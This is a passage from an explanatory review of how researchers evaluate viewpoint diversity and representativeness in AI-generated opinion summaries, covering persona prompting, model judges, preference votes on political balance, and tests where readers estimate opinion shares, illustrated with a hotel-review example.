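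The annotators chose the answer from the full persona in 27.4% of judgements and the answer from the occupation alone in 44.0%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a 36-point lead for the occupation to a 2-point lead for the full persona. Because this interval includes zero, the test doesn't establish that life stories make answers narrower, but any broadening that readers perceived was probably small. The annotators also agreed only weakly with each other on these pairs.

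Yao attributes this to the instructions, which told annotators not to count biographical detail unless it introduced a new point. An embedding changes when a teacher mentions growing up on a farm, even if the teacher's opinion stays the same.

The two methods also measured different things. The embedding measure pooled the opinions of all 20 personas, whereas annotators compared single answers. Suppose a teacher and a nurse each make two points about our hotel. When the personas include only occupations, both mention the noise and the price. When they include life stories, the teacher still mentions the noise and the price, but the nurse mentions the breakfast and the location. Together, the answers now make four different points instead of two, but each answer still makes only two, so an annotator who compared the nurse's two answers would be right to call them equal. Yao acknowledges this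 difference and doesn't present the human check as a validation of the embedding measure.

### When judges get a different definition

Judges can also reach different verdicts on the same answers because they define a good answer differently. Thakur and colleagues had their panel of language models judge the WARP answers under the two definitions described earlier, one that rewards accurate proportions and one that rewards more viewpoints.

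The table adds other methods to the earlier comparison of the W1 Minimizer with the determinantal point process. It shows how often each method's answers beat those from ordinary top-k retrieval. Each answer used five documents, and ties count as non-wins. The panel never compared the methods directly with each other.

| Method of choosing documents | Accurate proportions | More viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
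| Sampling in the population's proportions | 35% | Not reported |
| W1 Minimizer | 34% | 38% |
| Determinantal point process | 26% | 35% |
| W1-MMR | 23% | 36% |
| MMR | 13% | 26% |
| Random choice | 16% | 13% |

The W1 Minimizer leads under both definitions, but some of the other rankings change. MMR, which penalises similar documents, wins less often than random choice when the panel wants accurate proportions, but twice as often when it counts viewpoints. W1-MMR moves from 3 points behind the determinantal point process to 1 point ahead, a difference of only a comparison or two. A claim that one method gives more diverse answers than another therefore needs a definition of "diverse".

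The drop in the W1 Minimizer's lead from 8 points to 3 is weaker evidence that the definition matters. The panel also voted on how informative the answers were, and the W1 Minimizer's lead in that vote fell from 6 points (44% against 38%) to zero (40% each), even though the instructions for it hadn't changed. Either the new definition of fairness affected the judges' other votes, or leads of this size vary a lot from one round of judging to the next.

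Even documents sampled in the population's true proportions won only 35% of comparisons, so the W1 Minimizer's 34% is close to the best result we could expect on this test. Judges also agreed more when they counted viewpoints. For Llama and Mistral, agreement corrected for chance rose from 0.39 to 0.62. Thakur and colleagues suggest that viewpoints are easier to judge objectively. Higher agreement doesn't make coverage the better aim, though, because judges can agree on how many complaints an answer contains without knowing how many guests complained.

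### Do people want several views?

A preference test rewards diversity only if people prefer diverse answers. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, looked for such a preference in votes from LMArena. They found 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes and used language models to label each answer as either presenting several views or taking a position. Only 6% took a position.

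In 81 decided votes, one answer took a position and the other did not. The answer that took a position won 54% of these votes, which is not a significant preference. With so few votes, either side would have needed about 62% for a significant result, so the study could easily have missed a moderate preference.

Votes can also split almost evenly when every voter has a clear preference. Suppose everyone likes an answer from their own side best, a balanced answer second, and an answer from the other side least. A one-sided answer would then beat a balanced one only among voters who agree with it, so if 54% agreed, it would win 54% of the votes. To tell this apart from indifference, researchers have to know what the voters think about the issue.

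In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) recruited 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 contested issues, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. Each person stated a position on four of the issues and rated one answer about each. Some answers argued for one side. Balanced answers had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

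| | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Answer for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Answer for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 |

People slightly preferred answers from their own side to balanced ones. A balanced answer got about 0.06 less approval than a one-sided answer among readers who agreed with the one-sided answer, and about 0.21 more among readers who disagreed with it. A one-sided answer would therefore get higher average approval only if more than about 78% of its readers agreed with it.

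Some people objected strongly to balance, which the averages don't show. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for an answer from their own side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Balanced answers drew few strongly negative ratings, but people who disliked them complained of false balance more often than people who disliked other answers.

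The wording of the question affected the result. Agreement that an answer was "fair" was at most 2% lower for the balanced answer than for the one from people's own side, a smaller drop than in approval. A test that asks which answer people like may therefore penalise balance more than one that asks which is fair. These results come from two-sided answers on American political issues, so they are weak evidence about whether people want an answer about a hotel to include five views, or the exact share of guests who hold each.

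### Model judges on questions without consensus

Language models can give balanced answers and still take sides when they judge other answers. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on about 900 questions that divide people. Each question, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, had two defensible answers.

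When asked directly, the models often called a question debatable if the prompt offered that option. Each model then acted as a judge. Another copy of the model wrote up to 100 words in favour of each side, and the judge either compared the two texts or scored them separately. When comparing the texts, the models declared ties far less often than they had given neutral answers. When they scored the texts separately, ties were more common than neutral answers had been on some kinds of question and less common on others.

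Radharapu and colleagues also had people's answers to some of the questions. The more consistently a judge favoured one side, the further its verdicts were from the split among people. A judge can prefer a text for its reasoning rather than its side, and the judges did respond to the quality of the reasoning. But when models judged debates, their tendency to pick a winner hardly depended on which models had debated, which suggests the judge matters more than the arguments.

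The models are old, and the study's judges didn't compare balanced answers with one-sided ones. The study still points to a bias that swapping the answers' positions can't remove. A judge biased toward praise will choose hotel answer A over an equally one-sided answer full of complaints, whichever comes first. Researchers can check for this bias by giving the judge such pairs before the real test. If it consistently picks the same side, its later votes may reflect that bias instead of the range of opinions in the answers.

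### Two explanations for a disagreement

When a diversity score rises but readers see no improvement, the measure may be detecting differences that readers don't notice or need. For example, an embedding measure might respond to a persona's childhood. When a measure does this, researchers should change it or stop treating the gain as a benefit to readers.

But readers may also miss something that matters. Nobody who reads only answer A can tell that it leaves out two in five guests. The LMArena votes show that people can miss important faults even when an answer is simply wrong. Jung and colleagues looked at mathematical questions where two language models judged one answer correct and the other wrong. Users picked the correct answer only 74% of the time. Errors in a summary of opinions are harder to spot, because readers can't check the proportions by working through the answer. When readers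 can't see what is missing, researchers should keep the measure and give them more information or a more specific task.

A single vote fits both explanations. Three kinds of test can do more to separate them.

### Asking the people who hold each view

OvertonBench asks people who hold a view to judge whether an answer represents it fairly. This can detect a caricature that a check for whether the view is mentioned would miss. For the hotel, researchers would ask pleased guests and complaining guests separately how fairly the answer represents their view, then report both averages.

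This test is better at detecting missing or distorted views than at detecting wrong proportions. Guests who complained about noise might feel fully represented by an answer that gave noise 70% of its space, because they know their own opinion but not how many others share it.

Ratings of representation may also measure approval. Stray and colleagues asked people whether they approved of an answer, whether it was fair, and whether it included their own view, among other questions. The ratings rose and fell together so closely that they appeared to measure largely the same thing. A person who objects to an answer including the other side might therefore give it a low rating for representation even when it states their own view well.

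This complicates one of the paper's criticisms of OvertonBench. Stray and colleagues say that its score always improves when an answer includes more perspectives, and so ignores the downside for other groups. That is true of the definition, which counts the perspectives covered, but in practice a group counts as covered only if its average rating is at least 4 out of 5. If adding a second view lowered the first group's average from 4.1 to 3.9, and the second group's average was 4.2, the answer would still cover only one group. A follow-up question could reduce the confusion by asking people to quote the sentence that states their view, or to write what is missing from it.

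### Asking readers to estimate the shares

Researchers can test whether an answer conveys how opinion is divided by asking readers to estimate the division. Agrawal and colleagues' proposed theory includes what readers infer, but their experiment used the pairwise preference test as a stand-in for those inferences.

For the hotel, researchers could randomly assign people to read one answer or none, then ask, "Out of 100 guests, how many complained?" The true figure, $s$, is 40. If reader $i$ estimates $e_i$, the average error is

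$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |e_i - s| .$$

The table shows invented estimates from five people in each group.

| | Estimates | Average estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 14 |
| Answer A (praise only) | 0, 5, 5, 10, 20 | 8 | 32 |
| Answer B (right shares, muted praise) | 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 | 40 | 6 |
| Answer C (half rapture, half fury) | 45, 50, 50, 50, 55 | 50 | 10 |

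Answer A leaves people worse informed than reading nothing, and answer B reduces the error by 8 points. A preference test might not reveal either effect, since people could vote for A because it is clear and pleasant.

A test must calculate each reader's error before averaging. In the earlier example, a hundred people each get a one-sided answer, sixty with only praise and forty with only complaints. If they all believe what they read, sixty estimate that no guests complained and forty estimate that all of them did. Their average estimate is 40 percent, which is correct, but their average error is 48 percentage points.

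Answer C also does better than no answer in this test, because the question covers only the shares and not the strength of opinion. Researchers could instead have readers place 100 imaginary guests on the seven-step sentiment scale, and then use those placements to calculate W1. The placements of readers who took the answers literally would give the distances calculated earlier, 6 for answer B and 14 for answer C.

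The comparison group that reads nothing is essential because people often start with a mistaken idea of public opinion. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026) uses a survey in which Americans estimated what share of Americans supported a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The average estimate was 37%, and the true figure was 67%. If people read a summary and then estimated 50% on average, they would still be 17 points too low. Without the comparison group, the summary would look misleading, even though it might have brought their estimates 13 points closer to the true figure.

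The same paper models people as estimating support from their own opinion and their contacts' opinions. If that is roughly right, a group with more supporters will give higher estimates whatever it reads. Random assignment balances the number of supporters across groups on average, and recording each reader's own opinion would make the comparison more precise.

Readers can also know the correct percentage and still misjudge how divided opinion is, as Koehler's experiment with balanced comments showed. Researchers should therefore ask readers how divided opinion seems, as well as asking for a percentage. They should also ask what reasons lie behind each view, since a reader could correctly estimate that 40% of guests complained but wrongly think they all complained about the price.

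### Asking what is missing

Readers can judge omissions only after seeing the sources, but long collections of sources are hard to remember. Malon (2023), in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, argues that people can't reliably compare and count opinions across many reviews, and proposes software that does so. It checks each sentence of a summary against each review:

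$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{k=1}^{n} u_k \sum_{i=1}^{m} C(x_i, y_k) .$$

Here $m$ is the number of reviews and $n$ the number of sentences in the summary. $C(x_i, y_k)$ is 1 if review $x_i$ supports sentence $y_k$, and 0 otherwise. The term $u_k$ is 0 if $y_k$ repeats an earlier sentence or states something trivial, such as that the customer bought a shoe, and 1 otherwise.

Malon applied the measure to summaries of Amazon products with eight reviews each. Summaries written by people scored 0.22 to 0.24, so about two of the eight reviews supported a typical sentence. Sentences picked at random from the reviews scored almost as high, at 0.18 to 0.19. Software that chose sentences to raise the score reached 0.47.

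These results suggest that even eight reviews are hard to summarise representatively, but the measure doesn't reward diversity. Suppose six of ten hotel reviews praise the hotel and four complain of noise. A one-sentence summary with only the praise scores 0.6, and adding a sentence about the noise lowers the score to 0.5. People who try to include less common opinions will therefore score badly even if they count the reviews perfectly. The software's score of 0.47 is also inflated, because the same imperfect classifier both guided its choices and scored the result.

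The study does suggest an easier task for human readers. Malon asked workers whether one review mostly implied one summary sentence, and their labels matched the majority of three workers, which included their own vote, 92% of the time. A test of omissions could similarly show readers an answer beside one review at a time and ask whether the answer includes the reviewer's main point. Software or researchers could then add up the results.

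It is better to show readers at least one review for each known viewpoint than a random sample. Ten random reviews would almost certainly include a complaint about noise, but only 2% of guests mention the broken lift, so ten reviews would have an 18% chance of including it, and 50 would have a 64% chance. Readers should also see how common each viewpoint is, so that they don't mistake a rare complaint for a typical one. Researchers could also ask readers which omissions would affect their decision to book. A wheelchair user and a light sleeper would probably give different answers, so researchers should report their replies separately.

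Researchers can help separate the two explanations by asking readers which answer they prefer before and after seeing the reviews. Readers might first choose answer D over answer B because D's invented complaint about bedbugs makes it look more varied, then switch to B when they see that no guest mentioned bedbugs. That switch would show that their first choice reflected missing information. If readers have understood the reviews and still see no benefit in an answer with a higher diversity score, the score is probably counting something they don't need.
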